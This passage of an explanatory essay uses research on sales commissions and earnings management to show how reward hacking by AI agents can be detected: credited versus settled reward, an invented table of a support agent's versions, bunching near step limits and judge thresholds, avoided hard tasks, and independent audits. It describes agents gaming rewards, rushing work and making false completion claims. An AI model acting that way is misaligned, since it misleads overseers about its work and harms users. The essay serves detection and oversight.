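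Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a software vendor with an accelerating scale like this one. The data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, according to Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, then estimated the extra discount associated with timing that favored the salesperson. Salespeople gave significantly lower prices in quarters when closing the deal paid them more. The mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

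One reader of Kwak's post, with 25 years in the industry, blamed managers instead. In that reader's experience, managers press for every possible deal before the quarter ends and have to approve large discounts, and customers have learned to wait for those discounts. This could explain why discounts cluster at the end of a quarter, but it explains less well why they follow the individual salesperson's commission. That link to commissions makes Larkin's evidence stronger than end-of-quarter clustering alone. Kwak also points out that the commissions may make people work harder, which could offset some of the scheme's cost.

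Changes in effort can produce bunching without any shifting. Economists have found bunching at a firm where moving sales between periods was essentially impossible, so the salespeople had probably varied how hard they worked.

Managers may also change the target instead of the results. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, examined sales pay at 244 firms. Sales managers close to their own quotas had a personal reason to keep poor performers and lower their targets. Benson estimates that this incentive explains 13% to 15% of such decisions. If a training run suddenly produces many narrow passes, it is worth checking whether someone changed the pass mark before blaming the agent.

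Giving a bonus first and taking it back if the target is missed doesn't seem to help. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to bonuses paid in advance or afterwards. The dealerships paid in advance did worse, partly because they had more reason to game the target, though the estimates are imprecise. The theory behind such schemes is that people work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. An agent won't do this unless its reward formula treats losses and gains differently.

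### The missing small losses

If nobody managed earnings, the number of companies at each profit level should change fairly smoothly around zero. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. Their test divides profits into narrow intervals and compares the count in each one with the average of its two neighbours. If the intervals on either side of the smallest losses contain 300 and 500 companies, the expected count for the smallest losses is about 400, and a count of 250 would be suspicious.

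Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, concluded that the chart's shape is not in itself evidence of earnings management, because either of two research practices could distort it. Researchers usually divide each company's profit by a measure of its size, such as market value, and investors value loss-making companies differently from profitable ones. Researchers also sometimes leave out more companies on one side of zero than on the other.

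Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that these alternative methods hide the gap and don't show what created it. Without an adjustment for size, every company is measured with the same interval width. An interval of $2.5 million is a third of the market value of a typical company in the smallest quarter of companies, but about 0.1% of the value of a typical company in the largest quarter. A tiny company can't move its profit that far, while a big one can move it much further. When they set the width in proportion to company size, the gap appeared in the three larger quarters, but the evidence for the smallest was inconclusive.

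The history of the gap also counts against a purely statistical explanation. *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared* (Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson, 2015) found that the gap vanished from American annual accounts soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, although the statistical distortions supposed to cause it remained. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) found that it persisted in quarterly accounts, which don't require an audit.

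That fits with closer scrutiny having reduced the practice, but the law may not be the only cause. Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, considered the dotcom boom and a gradual decline as rival explanations. In Europe, the gap remained stable after new audit rules in 2006.

Even a real gap doesn't show which companies caused it or how. Roychowdhury notes that earlier researchers had looked for accounting adjustments among companies with small profits and found none. A manager who cancels an advertising campaign to avoid a loss affects the chart in the same way as one who invents a sale.

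### Revenue that outruns cash

A gap between a company's revenue and the cash it collects can be a sign that it records sales early, but growth alone can also produce one. When a company records a sale early, it has revenue but no payment yet, so what customers owe it grows faster than its sales. Now suppose customers always pay one quarter late and sales rise from 100 to 120 to 144 over three quarters. The company collects 100 in the second quarter and 120 in the third, so the gap widens from 20 to 24 even though it recorded no sales early.

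The sign can also be absent when something is wrong. Roychowdhury found no abnormal growth in unpaid customer bills among the suspect companies, and suggests that the companies may have sold the bills to finance firms for cash.

*Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (Dechow, Ge, Larson and Sloan, 2011) combines several signs into one score, using companies that the SEC had accused of misstating their accounts. The inputs include growth in unpaid customer bills and in inventories, the gap between profit and cash, and whether the company has recently issued shares or debt. The score is a multiple of the average risk. Known misstatements affected only about 0.4% of the yearly accounts in the data, so even a score of 2.5 means roughly a 1% chance of misstatement. Building a similar score for agents would require many past training runs with known false credit, which few teams are likely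 to have.

### A run that looks better as it gets worse

In a training run, credited reward corresponds most closely to revenue, and settled reward to cash. The figures below are invented. Five successive versions of a support agent each receive 1,000 tickets, 300 of them hard, with a limit of 60 steps per attempt. The agent earns one point when a ticket closes, and the ticket counts as reversed if it reopens within 30 days because the answer didn't work.

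| Version | Credited | Reversed | Settled | Reversal rate | Hard tickets attempted | Completions in the last 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 60 | 540 | 10% | 280 | 4% |
| 2 | 650 | 91 | 559 | 14% | 274 | 5% |
| 3 | 700 | 147 | 553 | 21% | 251 | 9% |
| 4 | 750 | 225 | 525 | 30% | 214 | 15% |
| 5 | 800 | 312 | 488 | 39% | 170 | 22% |

Credited and settled reward both rise until version 2. From version 2 to version 5, credited reward rises by 150 while settled reward falls by 71. The run would therefore have looked healthy in a check that stopped at version 2.

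Tracing every reopening to its cause takes a lot of work, so a designer might follow up only 200 randomly chosen credited tickets from each version. With samples that size, the increase in the reversal rate from version 2 to version 3 is just short of statistical significance, but the increase from version 2 to version 4 is easily significant. The fall in settled reward since version 2 would not be clear until version 5. The reversal rate is therefore the better warning sign, even though the designer cares about settled reward.

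Either alarm would come late. If a new version appears every week, the verdict on version 4 arrives about four versions later. The last two columns are available without waiting, and although they are weaker evidence, a change in them is a good reason to read transcripts immediately. Cursor similarly discovered that its agent was asking too many questions by noticing that its rate of edits was falling.

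| Sign | Innocent cause | A way to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Credited reward pulls ahead of settled reward | Recent outcomes have had less time to settle | Compare each batch with its own outcomes, after the same wait |
| Reversals rise with each version | Customers or outside software changed that month | Give an older version a random share of the same week's tickets |
| The agent attempts fewer hard tasks | It has learned to hand over cases that need a person | Have an earlier version try a sample of the tasks it declined |
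| Completions bunch near the step limit | The agent knows its limit and wraps up sensibly | Vary the limit at random, then compare reversal rates inside and outside the bunch |

Varying the step limit shows whether it causes the bunching. If half the attempts get 80 steps and their bunch moves to the last few steps before 80, the cause is the limit rather than task length. Even then, the bunching may not be gaming, since an agent that stops exploring with five steps left and submits a sound fix is doing what its users would want. Worse results within the bunch would point to rushed work or false completion claims. But hard tasks also take longer and fail more often, so the comparison has to be between tasks of similar difficulty.

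Scores can bunch in the same way just above a pass mark. Suppose an attempt earns its reward when a judge scores it at 0.80 or more, and hardly any attempts score between 0.78 and 0.80. The agent may have learned phrases that raise the judge's score. But if it can see its score before submitting, it may have kept improving the work until it passed. Burgstahler and Chuk's point about interval widths applies here, because an interval much wider than the amount the agent can raise its score will hide the bunching.

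A change in the mix of tasks can also hide a decline in the agent's performance. Suppose the reversal rate rises from 5% to 7% on easy tickets and from 25% to 30% on hard ones, while the share of credited tickets that are hard falls from half to a tenth. The overall reversal rate drops from 15% to 9.3%, even though the agent has become worse at both kinds. The designer should label each ticket's difficulty before the agent sees it and compare versions of the agent within each difficulty group.

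### Late audits outside the reward

The strongest check is to audit a random sample of attempts after their outcomes have settled, and never use the results in the reward. The audit can catch changes to the work as well as to the record, because the auditor looks at how things turned out for the customer. The sampling method described for forecasts also follows random attempts to the end, but it feeds the results back into training. An agent trained on an auditor's verdicts may learn to satisfy the auditor, and we would then have no independent way to detect that.

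The training program should choose the sample at random when the attempts begin, so that nobody can steer it towards good cases. Auditors shouldn't know which version they are judging. The sample should also include attempts that earned no credit. Otherwise the audit will miss good work that the verifier rejected and tasks that the agent avoided.

Some attempts also need a second check after the settlement window, for example at 90 days if credit becomes final at 30 days, to catch problems that appear late.

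Audit results can be inflated even when the audit is kept out of the reward, because designers also use them to decide which version to release. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and each audit has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. On average, the version with the best result will look about 4.7 points better than it is, through luck alone. A designer who picks a version this way needs a fresh sample to measure how good it is.
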